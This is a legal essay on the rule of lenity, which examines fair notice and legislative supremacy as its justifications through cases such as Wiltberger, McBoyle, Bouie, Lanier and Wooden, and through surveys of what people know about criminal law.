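# Fair notice and legislative supremacy as justifications for the rule of lenity

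## What the rule of lenity does and why it needs a justification

Under the rule of lenity, courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The rule covers doubts about the penalty as well as the crime. English judges used it before the American Revolution, a US federal court invoked it in 1794, and the Supreme Court followed in 1820. For most of its history, lawyers called it the strict construction of penal statutes. According to Shadgett's *A Unified Approach to Lenity* (2022), the present name first appeared in a 1958 Supreme Court opinion. In a survey of forty-two federal appellate judges that Shadgett cites, even those who generally distrusted interpretive rules tended to make an exception for this one.

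### A statute with two readings

Suppose a state enacts this law: "Whoever removes a plant from a state forest shall go to jail for up to six months." A walker takes a basket of mushrooms home from a state forest. The walker has committed a crime if "plant" is read broadly to mean anything that grows out of the ground, but not if it is read narrowly in its botanical sense, which excludes fungi. Ordinary usage gives some support to both readings, since greengrocers sell mushrooms among the vegetables, but schoolchildren learn that mushrooms are not plants.

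Modern courts apply the rule of lenity in two steps. The judge first consults the usual evidence of meaning, such as dictionaries and the rest of the statute. If the statute is still ambiguous, the judge adopts the narrower reading, which favors the defendant.

"Narrower" is easy to identify here, because everyone who is guilty on the botanical reading is also guilty on the broad one. Gryphon (2011) points out in *The Better Part of Lenity* that the rule gives much less guidance when each reading criminalizes something the other permits. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), which concerned a fraud statute protecting a right to "honest services". The majority limited the statute to bribes and kickbacks, which every plausible reading covered. Justice Antonin Scalia called the result "a dish the Court has cooked up all on its own", objecting that none of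 the competing readings had stopped at bribes and kickbacks.

### Language canons and substantive canons

Judges call their working rules of interpretation canons. A language canon is a generalisation about how people use words. If the forest statute read "any tree, shrub, flower or other plant", a judge could infer that "other plant" means something of the same sort as the first three, and most readers would infer the same without having heard of a canon. A language canon can be wrong about English, but judges use it only to find out what the statute means.

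A substantive canon favours a result because of a value outside the text. For instance, courts presume that a new statute does not apply to past conduct, and they look for a reading that keeps the country in compliance with international law. Lenity is a substantive canon because a word like "plant" is no more likely to have its botanical sense when a statute imposes a jail term than when it sets a permit fee.

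Some judges have tried to explain substantive canons as ordinary interpretation. Scalia suggested that a few might be only exaggerated statements of how people normally read, since anyone would expect Congress to say so outright if it meant to do something as extraordinary as abolish a state's immunity from lawsuits. Amy Coney Barrett examined such attempts in *Substantive Canons and Faithful Agency* in 2010, ten years before she joined the Supreme Court. She reports that most scholars have rejected them and that even their proponents advance them half-heartedly. The attempt looks especially weak for lenity, because English judges once openly used the rule against Parliament, as the history below shows.

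### Why a substantive canon needs defending

On the conventional view, a court must act as the legislature's faithful agent and give a statute the meaning the legislature most probably enacted, whether that meaning is broad or narrow. If the judge in the mushroom case has consulted every available source and finds the two readings equally likely, choosing the narrow one is consistent with that duty, because neither reading is better. But if the judge thinks the broad reading is twice as likely as the narrow one and still acquits because of lenity, the court has knowingly rejected what the legislature more probably meant, and someone may fairly ask what entitles it to do that.

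The law professors Benjamin Eidelson and Matthew Stephenson have turned this worry into a general argument. MacPhee (2026) sets it out in *The Textualist Basis for Substantive Canons* in order to answer it. They argue that whenever a substantive canon affects a decision, it must lead the court to a different result from the one the words alone would have produced, so a judge committed to the words cannot use one. The argument doesn't quite hold for ties, where the words alone produce no result to depart from, but it seems right for the two-to-one case.

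MacPhee replies on behalf of textualism, the view that a statute means what its words would convey to a reasonable reader at the time of enactment. If the law is that meaning, there is no separate legislative intent for lenity to frustrate. Reasonable readers also rely on more than the printed words. If a statute orders the "winning party" to pay the other side's legal fees, they see a misprint and read "losing". If a criminal statute resembles an old common-law crime but doesn't mention the defendant's state of mind, trained readers infer a requirement of mens rea, the guilty knowledge or intent that the older crime required. If readers likewise expect doubts in a criminal statute to be resolved in favor of the accused, then a judge who applies lenity is reading the statute as a reasonable reader would.

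This may succeed as a defence of textualism, but lenity still needs a justification. A prosecutor who reads "plant" broadly is presumably a reasonable reader too. To show that reasonable readers ought to favour narrow readings of criminal statutes, one has to explain what is good about favouring them.

### Barrett's argument from the Constitution

Barrett argues that when two readings are equally plausible, Congress has in effect left the choice to the court, so a judge may make it on any sensible ground, including fairness to the accused. She finds a canon harder to defend when it leads the court to reject the more plausible reading for one the words merely permit, because a judge who follows it is serving something besides the legislature's instructions.

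Barrett finds a possible justification in judicial review, the power of American courts to refuse to apply a statute that violates the Constitution. A court using that power acts as the agent of the Constitution, not of Congress. On this reasoning, if the Constitution can justify setting a statute aside, it may also justify the milder step of pushing unclear words towards a constitutional value. A canon that pushes words in this way is therefore legitimate only so far as it protects such a value. General notions of fairness or good policy may still break ties, but they cannot justify such a canon.

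Barrett adds that no canon may override plain words, that the value behind a canon must be specific enough for Congress to foresee how it will affect a statute, and that the canon must actually promote that value. Barrett also acknowledges a weakness in the argument, which is that such canons usually protect more than the Constitution requires. For example, the Constitution presumably allows a legislature to jail people for picking mushrooms, but lenity makes that harder to do. Barrett answers that a legislature can undo an unwelcome reading by rewriting the statute, whereas it cannot undo a ruling that the statute is unconstitutional, and that two centuries of practice carry some weight. Barrett still calls the conclusion tentative and says the argument is not "rock solid".

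Barrett never decides whether lenity qualifies, although later writers sometimes suggest the question is more settled. If the rule serves only a general concern for defendants, it can do no more than break ties. Barrett notes that others connect it with notice, as part of the constitutional guarantee of due process, and with the separation of powers, but doubts in a footnote that "separation of powers", stated so broadly, is specific enough to justify departing from a statute's most natural meaning. Shadgett and Gryphon both treat the rule as resting on constitutional values. Shadgett concludes that if those values make lenity legitimate, any version of the rule should be assessed by how well it protects them.

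### *United States v. Wiltberger*

The leading early American case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820). A jury convicted Wiltberger, master of the American merchant ship *Benjamin Rush*, of manslaughter for killing one of his seamen. The killing happened on board, about thirty-five miles above the mouth of the Tigris, a river in China. Whether an American court could try him depended on a federal criminal statute of 1790.

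Section 8 of that statute punished murder committed "upon the high seas, or in any river, haven, basin or bay" outside the jurisdiction of a state. Section 12 punished manslaughter, but only "upon the high seas". As written, the Act allowed a man to be hanged for murder on the Tigris but did not allow a federal trial for manslaughter there. The government argued that Congress could not have wanted this, and asked the Court to read section 8's longer list of places into section 12.

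Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for a unanimous Court, refused. He conceded that it was "extremely improbable" that Congress had intended such differences of place, but held that probability is not a safe guide for a court reading a penal statute. He gave two grounds for strict construction. One is "the tenderness of the law for the rights of individuals". The other is that the power to punish belongs to the legislature, so the legislature, not the court, must define a crime and fix its punishment.

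Marshall also said that courts must not read penal laws so strictly that they defeat the legislature's obvious intention, and that they must find that intention in the statute's words. Shadgett sees two concerns here, ordinary faithful agency and forbearance. Forbearance is a court's extra caution against reading a criminal statute too broadly, even if that sometimes means reading it too narrowly.

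The case may have required little forbearance. Marshall thought that "high seas", in common speech, could never extend to a river half a mile wide in the interior of a country. He also argued that Congress had put the limit in section 12 deliberately, because each section of the Act described its own places in full. That argument is hard to reconcile with the admission of improbability. His reading also means the Court was refusing to add words, whereas in the mushroom case the choice was between two fair readings of the same words. *Wiltberger* is firm authority against extending a penal statute to conduct its language leaves out, but weaker authority for preferring the less likely of two readings that the language allows.

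Other early decisions show the same pattern. Barrett read the federal cases from 1789 to 1840 that applied any canon and found that courts repeatedly insisted they had to choose the best interpretation of a penal statute, not the narrowest. They discussed lenity more than any other substantive canon, but it seldom changed a result.

Marshall's two grounds in *Wiltberger* do not include fair notice, although the idea was already in circulation. In 1810 Justice Brockholst Livingston, sitting in a lower federal court, wrote that ignorance of the law is no excuse, but that some indulgence is due when the ignorance comes from obscure wording.

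### What became of tenderness

Marshall's first justification is the older one. A sixteenth-century English treatise that Barrett quotes explains strict construction by the law's kindness to people in trouble: "nor it will not pulle him on his nose that is on his knees". English judges acted on this idea with some boldness at a time when Parliament punished many kinds of theft with death. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, records a statute that made it a capital crime to steal "sheep, or other cattle". The judges considered "other cattle" too vague to support a death sentence and applied the statute only to sheep. At its next session, Parliament had to pass another statute listing bulls, cows, oxen, steers, bullocks, heifers, calves and lambs by name.

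American courts inherited the rule but largely dropped the defiance. Judges began to describe strict construction as a restraint on themselves that kept them from stretching a statute to cover conduct that seemed just as bad as what it listed. In 1812, Justice Joseph Story said that a court may neither soften the sentence the legislature has laid down nor make the law harsher by enlarging doubtful expressions.

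Some scholars still defend a liberty-based version of the rule, and the American constitutional order gives them some support because it favours the accused in several ways. For example, a judge may overrule a jury's guilty verdict but not an acquittal. Shadgett nevertheless abandons tenderness as the basis of lenity, for what seems a good reason. Mercy is shown to a particular defendant in a particular case, whereas lenity settles what the statute means for everybody, including unsympathetic defendants such as a ship's master who has killed one of his crew. On Barrett's account, a general tenderness towards defendants is also too diffuse a value to justify much more than breaking a tie.

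### The two modern justifications

Two other reasons are now the main justifications for the rule. The first is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to learn from the law, before they act, what the state will punish and how severely. Courts usually trace this idea to *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). The second is legislative supremacy, the principle that only the legislature may make conduct a crime and set its punishment, and that courts may not do so by interpretation. This was Marshall's other ground, and *United States v. Bass* (1971) restated it.

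Either justification has to explain whom the rule protects. Harawa, in *Reviving lenity* (2025), describes lenity as a decision about whether the government or the defendant bears the risk of uncertainty in the criminal law. That describes the rule's effect but not the reason for it. The walker with the mushrooms benefits under both justifications, but fair notice treats protecting the walker as the rule's purpose, while legislative supremacy treats the walker's benefit as a side effect of guarding the legislature's authority against judges.

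A justification must also explain why lenity favors the defendant. Faithful agency by itself gives no reason to prefer the narrower reading, because a court that wrongly acquits a defendant has misread the statute just as badly as one that wrongly convicts. Swain, in *An Originalist Case for a Robust Rule of Lenity* (2025), argues for a strong version of the rule on constitutional grounds but still grants that a legislature may sometimes have preferred the broad reading that lenity rules out.

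Courts also have to decide when the rule stops applying. Marshall said it yields to the obvious intention of the legislature, as expressed in its words. But the forest service might also put up a sign at the gate saying that "plant" includes mushrooms, or the legislature might add a clause telling courts to read the statute liberally, as Congress did in the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, its main law against organised crime. The sign affects what the walker could have known, and the clause is evidence of what the legislature wanted, so a judge has to know what lenity is for before deciding whether either displaces it.

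## The fair-warning argument in McBoyle v. United States

According to the government's evidence in the Tenth Circuit's *McBoyle v. United States* (1930), the first appeal in the case, William McBoyle ran a commercial airport at Galena, Illinois, and in October 1926 persuaded one of his pilots, A. J. Lacey, to steal an airplane. Lacey took the plane from a field at Ottawa, Illinois. McBoyle changed its serial number, painted over the alteration and sent Lacey towards Texas. Lacey got as far as Guymon, Oklahoma. McBoyle then gave him a second airplane of the same make to leave in place of the stolen one and fool the police, but Lacey crashed it in Kansas. McBoyle denied everything except some telegrams between the two men, which he said were about liquor.

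The government relied on the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, which made it a federal crime to move a motor vehicle across state lines knowing it was stolen. The maximum penalty was five years in prison and a $5,000 fine, and McBoyle received three years and a $2,000 fine. The Act defined "motor vehicle" to include automobiles, automobile trucks, automobile wagons, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane is none of the vehicles listed by name, so the conviction depended on the closing phrase.

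The Tenth Circuit upheld McBoyle's conviction. The judges consulted dictionaries, which defined a vehicle broadly as a means of conveyance, and noted that the Latin *vehiculum* could mean a ship. They also argued that Congress had already named every known kind of self-propelled land vehicle, so the statute's closing phrase had to cover something else, such as airplanes and motorboats. The second argument is better but not conclusive, because a legal encyclopedia that the court quoted mentions traction engines and road rollers, which move under their own power on land and are not automobiles.

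### How Holmes read "vehicle"

In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. He granted that "vehicle" could "etymologically" mean a conveyance on land, water or air, and that Congress had sometimes extended its meaning in that direction. But in everyday speech, he wrote, the word "calls up the picture of a thing moving on land".

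Holmes thought the statute also used "vehicle" to mean something that moves on land. The trucks, wagons and motorcycles on its list all run on the ground, and he thought the words about rails also pointed to land vehicles. An older federal definition limited vehicles to transport on land, and a tariff act of 1930 repeated the limit and expressly excluded aircraft. The Act's wording also followed earlier motor-vehicle laws in five states, none of which concerned flying. Finally, airplanes were well known in 1919, yet Congress did not mention them in its committee reports or debates.

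Holmes concluded that it was "impossible" to read such a list as including airplanes. If he meant this literally, the statute was clear and he needed no special rule for criminal laws to decide the case. *Wiltberger* presents the same difficulty. Holmes also does not mention strict construction.

Solan (1998), in *Law, Language, and Lenity*, doubts that the word "vehicle" was so clear, and uses a finding from psychology to explain why the two courts disagreed. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch showed that people understand a category partly through its typical members, so they consider a chair a good example of furniture and a lamp a marginal one. The appeals court had asked whether an airplane met the definition of a vehicle, while Holmes asked whether it resembled what people picture when they hear the word. Solan thinks Holmes knew that an airplane is a vehicle in the wider sense.

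Solan also points out that Holmes did not always read statutes this way. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), a prosecution for obstructing military recruitment, Holmes admitted that "recruiting" makes people think of volunteers but still held that it covered the draft. So he needed another reason to let the popular picture decide McBoyle's case, and he gives one in his final paragraph.

Holmes conceded in *McBoyle* that a criminal is unlikely to "carefully consider the text of the law" before a murder or a theft. He still thought it reasonable to warn the world, "in language that the common world will understand", of what the law will do when someone crosses a certain line. For the warning to be fair, he added, the line should be as clear as possible.

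### The premises of the argument

Holmes did not set the argument out formally. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. A state may fairly punish an act only if the person could have learned from the law, beforehand, that the act was punishable.
2. People learn from the law through its words, which they take in their ordinary sense.
3. If the words leave ordinary people unsure whether they cover an act, people cannot learn from those words that the act is punishable.
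4. Courts therefore may not enforce a criminal statute against acts that its words cover only doubtfully.

The words "could have learned" reflect Holmes's concession that criminals are unlikely to consider the text of the law carefully before they act. He asks only that people have the opportunity to find out what the law forbids, although that opportunity may be worth little when few people read statutes.

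The argument in *McBoyle* depends mainly on the premise about ordinary sense, which rules out the appeals court's reliance on Latin. But this premise does not always help the defendant, because the popular sense of a word is sometimes wider than the technical one. If nearly everyone thinks of mushrooms as plants, the walker in the state forest had fair warning, and the botanist's narrower definition is no defence.

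The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Someone who reads an unclear statute learns that the act may be a crime. The Supreme Court has acknowledged that a vague statute gives a potential defendant "some notice" that a question may arise. A walker who is unsure whether a statute covers picking mushrooms can avoid the risk by not picking them.

The usual reply is that nobody should have to "speculate as to the meaning of penal statutes" at the risk of prison, in the words of *Lanzetta v. New Jersey* (1939). The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context*, a guide for members of Congress, links clear lines to people's choice about whether to stay within them. If doubt counted as a warning, cautious people would have to give up everything near the line, including things the legislature meant to leave legal. This seems a good answer for mushroom picking,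 but it is less convincing for airplane theft, where there is little innocent activity nearby to protect.

If the third premise holds, it also changes the question a judge has to answer. A judge acting as the legislature's faithful agent should convict if she thinks the broad reading of "plant" is twice as likely as the narrow one. On the notice argument, she should instead ask whether an ordinary reader could have been reasonably sure that the statute covered mushrooms, and a one-in-three chance that it didn't leaves considerable room for honest doubt.

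### To whom, of what, and through what source

"Fair notice" is vague until we specify who must be able to get the notice, what they must be able to learn from it, and where they should have to look.

Shadgett calls fair notice "audience-centric" because it concerns what the reader understands, not what the legislator intended. For most criminal statutes, the audience is the general public. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court described a hypothetical reader, "a person of ordinary intelligence", so it doesn't matter whether the actual defendant had read the statute.

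The fair-warning argument also depends on when the statute is read. Solan mentions the possible criticism that Holmes should have used the picture "vehicle" called up in 1931, when the Court decided the case, instead of the one Congress had in 1919. For the notice argument, the better date is October 1926, when McBoyle was deciding what to do and needed the warning, rather than either of those years.

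Some statutes have a narrower audience, such as Shadgett's example of a criminal provision in a securities law. Professional securities traders know more about the relevant law than the public does, so a court may reasonably hold them to a technical meaning that other people would not understand. McBoyle was in the aviation business, but that shouldn't matter, because a law against moving stolen vehicles applies to everybody. Shadgett objects that the modern two-step method leaves no room for such distinctions, because by the time a judge considers fair notice, it is too late to ask which tools of interpretation suited the audience.

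People do not have fair warning merely because they can tell that an act is wrong. A man who repaints a serial number presumably knows that he is doing something illegal. But if Holmes read the Act correctly, McBoyle could not have learned from it that sending the plane to Oklahoma exposed him to five years in a federal prison. Holmes's phrase about what the law will do when someone crosses the line is broad enough to include the penalty.

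Shadgett emphasizes this because many disputes about unclear criminal statutes concern only the sentence. In *Ebeling v. Morgan* (1915), the Supreme Court held that a man who cut open six mail sacks in a single robbery had committed six offences rather than one, and upheld his fifteen-year sentence. In *Deal v. United States* (1993), the dissent's narrower reading would have cut the defendant's sentence by seventy-five years. People who know they are committing a crime may still have a claim to know how severe the punishment is.

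Notice should come first from the text of the statute. In a 1945 case the Supreme Court recalled the Roman emperor Caligula, who was said to have published his laws in tiny handwriting and posted them in a corner where nobody could copy them. Committee reports and floor debates are not much easier for the public to consult, so legislative history counts for little under the notice argument. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), which Shadgett quotes, the Court said that the need for fair warning makes it "rare" for legislative history to support a broader reading than the text clearly warrants.

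The restriction applies only to broader readings of a statute. Holmes himself read the Act narrowly partly because airplanes were not mentioned in the congressional debates. That is consistent with his argument, because nobody is unfairly surprised when a statute covers less than it seemed to.

In practice, courts have not followed the argument this far. Romantz (2018) observes in *Reconstructing the Rule of Lenity* that the Supreme Court claims to uphold both justifications for lenity but has favoured the separation of powers over fair warning since the 1950s. The Court tests whether the traditional tools of interpretation can resolve the ambiguity, which amounts to asking whether Congress addressed the point. If legislative history is among those tools, a judge can resolve the doubt against the defendant using documents that no ordinary reader would have seen.

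### *Bouie* and *Lanier*

Holmes appealed to what was reasonable and fair and did not mention the Constitution. The omission matters if Barrett is right that a general idea of fairness can only break ties. The constitutional basis for fair warning came later, in a case about racial segregation.

On March 14, 1960, two Black college students sat down in the restaurant section of Eckerd's Drug Store in Columbia, South Carolina. The store welcomed Black customers in its other departments but kept the restaurant for whites. There was no evidence of a sign stating this policy. After the students sat down, an employee put up a chain with a "no trespassing" sign. The manager and a police officer told them to leave, and the police arrested them when they stayed.

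South Carolina convicted the students under a statute against entering someone's land after notice from the owner forbidding it. The students had received no such notice. The state's highest court still upheld the convictions, holding that the statute also covered people who stayed after the owner had asked them to leave. Since a state's highest court has the last word on what the state's statutes mean, the federal justices could not adopt the narrower reading. They had to decide whether the Constitution allowed the state to punish people under the broader one.

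In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it did not. Justice William Brennan based the decision on due process, the guarantee that the government will not take away life, liberty or property without fair legal proceedings. He thought a precise statute that a court later stretches is worse than a vague one, because it "lulls the potential defendant into a false sense of security". He also reasoned that if the Constitution forbids a legislature from making past conduct criminal, a court cannot do the same thing by interpretation.

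The evidence of surprise was strong. For ninety-five years the state's courts had required notice before entry. Two months after the sit-in, the legislature passed a new law against refusing to leave, which it would hardly have needed if the old law already covered the case. When one of the students asked why they had to go, the officer answered "breach of the peace", which was a different offence.

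The manager and the police had told the students face to face to leave, but Brennan still found that the statute's words gave them "no warning whatever". For the Court, the warning had to come from the law, because the students could learn from a demand to leave only what the store wanted, not that staying was criminal trespass.

*Bouie* protects people only against readings that nobody could have foreseen. It would probably not help the mushroom picker, because a ruling that mushrooms are plants would not be very surprising. The rule of lenity covers cases like this, where a broad reading is foreseeable but uncertain.

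The U.S. Supreme Court brought the two protections together in *United States v. Lanier* (1997). David Lanier, a state judge in rural Tennessee, had sexually assaulted several women in his chambers. A federal jury convicted him under a post-Civil War civil rights statute that makes it a crime to use official power to wilfully deprive a person of constitutional rights, but does not list those rights. The appeals court threw out his convictions and twenty-five-year sentence because the Supreme Court had never recognised the right in question in a case with "fundamentally similar" facts.

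Justice David Souter, writing for a unanimous Court, quoted Holmes's warning passage and described three forms of the fair-warning requirement. First, courts refuse to enforce hopelessly vague statutes. Second, lenity, which Souter described as a "junior version of the vagueness doctrine", limits an ambiguous statute to conduct it clearly covers. Third, under *Bouie*, courts may not apply a novel reading to conduct that nothing in earlier law had fairly disclosed as criminal. The test in each case is whether the statute, alone or as courts had interpreted it, made it "reasonably clear at the relevant time that the defendant's conduct was criminal".

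This test did not favour Lanier. The Court held that the appeals court had demanded too much, and sent the case back. It said that lower-court decisions can also give fair warning, and that the facts of earlier cases need not match. Souter borrowed an example from one of the appeals judges. No one has ever sued welfare officials for selling foster children into slavery, but officials who did so could hardly claim they had no warning.

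*Lanier* is good but not conclusive authority for connecting lenity with due process, and so for regarding it as the kind of canon Barrett could accept. Souter described lenity, but the Court did not use it to decide the case. Nor did the Court hold that a judge violates the Constitution by choosing the broader of two fair readings.

The standard in *Lanier* is also looser than the one in *McBoyle*. Holmes wanted language that the common world would understand, whereas Souter accepted a statute "as construed". Ordinary people rarely read appellate decisions or committee reports. If the decisions still count as notice, then notice means something like what a person could find out with a lawyer's help, and a lawyer can find a committee report too. It seems right to distinguish the two on the ground that a court's ruling has legal force and a committee's report does not, but that distinction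 concerns who has authority to settle the law rather than what people can learn.

### Holmes's last sentence

Holmes also addresses authority in *McBoyle*, in the sentence just after the passage Souter quotes. He refuses to extend the Act to aircraft merely because a similar policy seems to apply, or on the "speculation" that, had Congress thought of airplanes, "very likely broader words would have been used".

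The first half of the sentence still concerns warning, since it refers to the picture that the statute's words evoke "in the common mind", but the refusal to speculate does not depend on it. If the bill's sponsor had written to McBoyle in 1926 that Congress would certainly have added airplanes had anyone raised the subject, McBoyle could have guessed how a court might read the Act. But Congress would still not have enacted the broader words, so Holmes's objection to supplying them would be just as strong. Marshall had taken the same position on the gap in the *Wiltberger* statute.

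The only authority Holmes cited for the sentence was the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bhagat Singh Thind* (1923), an odd choice. *Thind* was a civil case in which the government wanted to cancel the American citizenship of a man born in Punjab. The statute opened naturalisation to "free white persons". The Court held that these words meant what the "common man" understood by them, whatever ethnologists might say, and that they did not include Thind. The Court had therefore used the popular meaning of words against an individual eight years before it used popular meaning in McBoyle's favour.

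The page that Holmes cited supports reading statutes in their popular sense, but not his refusal to guess what Congress would have written. Just before that page, the Court in that earlier case had relied on such a guess. It repeated a previous ruling that the statute covers a group only if one can say that the lawmakers would have changed the wording to include the group had someone suggested it.

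Holmes did not explain further why a court should not fill such a gap. The Supreme Court came closer to explaining this in a footnote to *Lanier*, where Souter wrote that the fair-warning requirement "also reflects the deference due to the legislature", which has the power to define crimes and their punishment. The first case he cited for this was *Wiltberger*.

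## Whether fair notice is a fiction when few people read statutes

Holmes conceded in *McBoyle* that a thief is unlikely to study the statute before stealing, and critics of the fair-notice argument have built on that concession. If hardly anyone reads criminal statutes, an unclear one misleads hardly anyone, and a judge who acquits for lack of notice seems to be protecting an expectation the defendant never had. This complaint combines four objections, which target different parts of Holmes's argument and vary in strength. They are that ordinary people do not know the law, that the defendant usually knew the act was wrong, that courts disregard the public's ignorance almost everywhere else, and that lenity acquits people whom the statute did not mislead.

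### What people know about the criminal law

Holmes's argument depends on people learning from the law's words. Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith (2001), in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, tested whether people learn the law at all. They chose four states whose criminal law differed from most other states' on an important point. Wisconsin required bystanders to help someone in danger if they could do so safely, and South Dakota required people to report a known felon. North Dakota and Wisconsin required people under attack to try to retreat before using deadly force. Texas allowed owners to use deadly force merely to protect property. If residents knew their own state's law, they should have described it differently from people in the other states.

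The researchers emailed 700 employees of state universities, and 203 took part. Everyone read four short stories, one for each law. In one, Albert finds a woman with a serious head wound after a mugging. He is late for a film, so he runs past several public telephones without calling for help. Respondents first gave their own view of the right punishment and then said what they thought their state would impose. The table shows how many expected their state to punish the conduct.

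| Conduct in the story | Respondents in states where it was a crime | Respondents in states where it was legal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving an injured stranger without help | 36% | 39% |
| Not reporting a known felon | 80% | 76% |
| Killing an attacker instead of retreating | 79% | 71% |
| Killing a fleeing burglar to recover property | 77% | 49% |

Only the Texas law made a clear difference, and even there about half the respondents got it wrong. Darley and colleagues doubt that Texans had learned the rule from their criminal code. They think it more likely that local opinion had produced a lenient law, so Texans who relied on their own opinions happened to guess better. In all four stories, respondents' views about the right punishment predicted what they believed the law to be. Nearly half the respondents had a master's degree or higher. They had lived in their state for an average of 28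 years, but long residence did not improve their guesses.

The study was small, its respondents were not a random sample, and laws that differ from those of most states are probably the hardest to guess. But later research found similar results. In *Law, Belief and Aspiration*, Rowell asked 869 people in six states about ten of their own state's laws. Respondents were wrong about a third of the time, according to Brian Tamanaha's 2017 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. On whether people must report a felony, 53% were wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing. Respondents did no better on the topics they considered important.

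Poor publicity may explain some of this. When Darley and colleagues searched newspapers from the state capitals, they found nothing about the unusual laws outside Texas. But publicity doesn't seem to solve the problem. Two years after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, the health research organisation KFF surveyed 3,901 women aged 18 to 49 for *Abortion Experiences, Knowledge, and Attitudes Among Women in the U.S.* (2024). Only 45% could correctly describe the legal status of abortion in their own state, while 23% were wrong and about a third were unsure. KFF asked whether abortion was legal, not whom the state would prosecute, so this is only indirect evidence about criminal law.

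The pattern extends to civil law. *An Empirical Study of Family Law Understanding* (Colby and Ryznar 2019) found that people's beliefs about creditors' rights do not vary with their state's rules, and that divorced people are no better informed than those who have never divorced. *Do People Know the Law?* (2021), a review of the research, reports that ignorance of the law is common among professionals as well as the general public.

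These surveys are strong evidence against the idea that people learn criminal law from its wording. People mostly seem to guess it from their sense of right and wrong. The implications for lenity are less clear. Many respondents erred on the side of caution. In states with no duty to report a felon, most thought the state would punish someone who kept quiet. They may give up some freedom, but they will not be punished unexpectedly. The 64% of Wisconsin respondents who did not expect the state to punish Albert have a better complaint, but lenity would not help them because their mistake did not come from an ambiguous statute.

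A defender of the rule of lenity cannot say that it protects what people actually know about the law. If that were its purpose, courts would also have to acquit people who had never heard of a clear statute.

The better reply is that the state owes people an opportunity to know the law, whether or not they take it. Few people would excuse Caligula for posting laws in tiny handwriting, even if most Romans never read laws.

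Some people do take the opportunity to find out what the law forbids. Companies have lawyers check a new product before they sell it, and public officials can ask a government lawyer whether they may accept a gift. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's Narrow Construction of Federal Criminal Laws* describes a recent case about such gifts. The Supreme Court read a federal gratuities statute narrowly, partly because the government's reading would have left state and local officials without fair notice. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that lenity was really behind the decision.

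Tamanaha asks how far legal advice can support the idea of fair notice, since lawyers are expensive and people may seldom consult them in advance. Nobody hires a lawyer before picking mushrooms, but a walker might ask a forest ranger, who cannot give a useful answer if the statute is unclear. The words of a statute can therefore matter to people who never read them. This supports part of Holmes's premise about words, though the people who tell others about the law may not understand it either.

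### The thief who knows that theft is wrong

Another objection accepts that people should be able to foresee punishment but denies that they need a statute to foresee it. Dan Kahan, a law professor, raises it in *Lenity and Federal Common Law Crimes* (1994), and so does an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, "The New Rule of Lenity" (2006). McBoyle is the obvious example, because a man who arranges a theft does not need Congress to tell him that he may go to prison. If he had read the Act closely enough to notice that "vehicle" might not cover aircraft, he would have been looking for a gap in the law that would let him commit a theft, and it is hard to see why the state should have to help him find one.

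This objection is to the premise that people must be able to learn from the law itself that an act is punishable. If it is right, their conscience gives them enough warning.

That seems largely true of theft, but legislatures also punish many things that nobody would recognise as wrong without being told, such as taking the wrong kind of plant from a state forest. Darley and colleagues quote the legal scholar John Coffee, who wrote in 1991 that any clear line between civil and criminal law had disappeared from federal law over the previous decade. People can't rely on conscience to recognise a purely regulatory crime, so the statute is their only source of warning.

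Conscience is not always a good guide to whether a serious wrong is a crime, either. Presumably most of the Wisconsin respondents thought badly of Albert, but only 36% expected the state to punish him. People rightly distinguish what is wrong from what is criminal, because much bad behaviour is legal.

Even when everyone knows that an act is criminal, they cannot work out from conscience how severe the punishment will be. The Supreme Court's decision in *Wooden v. United States* (2022) shows how much may depend on this. In 1997 William Wooden and three other men broke into a storage facility in Georgia, smashed through the interior walls, and stole from ten units. Wooden pleaded guilty to ten burglaries. In 2014 he let a police officer into the house out of the cold, and the officer saw guns that Wooden could not legally possess because of his convictions.

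The gun offence normally carried a maximum of ten years, and probation officials at first recommended 21 to 27 months. But another federal statute imposed a minimum of fifteen years on anyone with three earlier violent felonies committed on different "occasions". The lower courts treated each storage unit as a separate occasion, and Wooden received 188 months, almost sixteen years.

All nine justices agreed that this was wrong. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, compared the burglaries to a wedding, which is one occasion even though the ceremony, dinner and dancing follow one another. Wooden surely knew that burglary was a crime, but he could not have known from that whether one night's burglaries would count once or ten times.

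This reply depends on the idea that people who knowingly break the law make themselves liable to the punishment announced for the offence, and not to whatever a court later thinks they deserve. If that is right, the airplane thief can legitimately complain about an unannounced federal sentence, though not about being treated as a thief. The reply cannot depend on what criminals calculate, because there is no reason to think that burglars know sentencing law better than university employees know the duty to retreat.

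### Ignorance of the law is no excuse

John Jeffries, another law professor, argued in *Legality, Vagueness, and the Construction of Penal Statutes* (1985) that when courts explain lenity, they insist that people must be able to learn of a punishment beforehand, but they do not take notice seriously in the rest of the criminal law. They presume that people know the contents of obscure legal sources, and they ordinarily refuse to excuse defendants who did not know that a statute existed.

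One answer starts from Justice Livingston's view that obscure wording calls for some indulgence. Someone who never looked up a clear statute could have learned the law by doing so, while someone who looked up an unclear one still does not know what the law is. Refusing to excuse ignorance is supposed to give people a reason to find out what the law is, which makes sense only if there is something definite to find out. To that extent, lenity is consistent with refusing to excuse ignorance.

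But this does not answer the point about obscure sources. Suppose an appeals court decided thirty years ago, in a case about truffles, that "plant" includes fungi. *Lanier* lets earlier decisions count as warning, so that ruling may be enough to convict the walker, although hardly anyone but a lawyer would have known where to find it. Jeffries seems right that courts often accept notice that only a lawyer could find.

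Notice to lawyers still has value, but it supports lenity less than one might expect, because any fixed rule for reading unclear statutes lets people who know the rule plan. Suppose no court has ruled on mushrooms, and a lawyer thinks the broad reading is likelier but far from certain. If courts apply a strong rule of lenity, the lawyer can tell a client that picking mushrooms is safe. But if courts always chose the harsher reading, the lawyer could advise the client just as definitely not to pick them.

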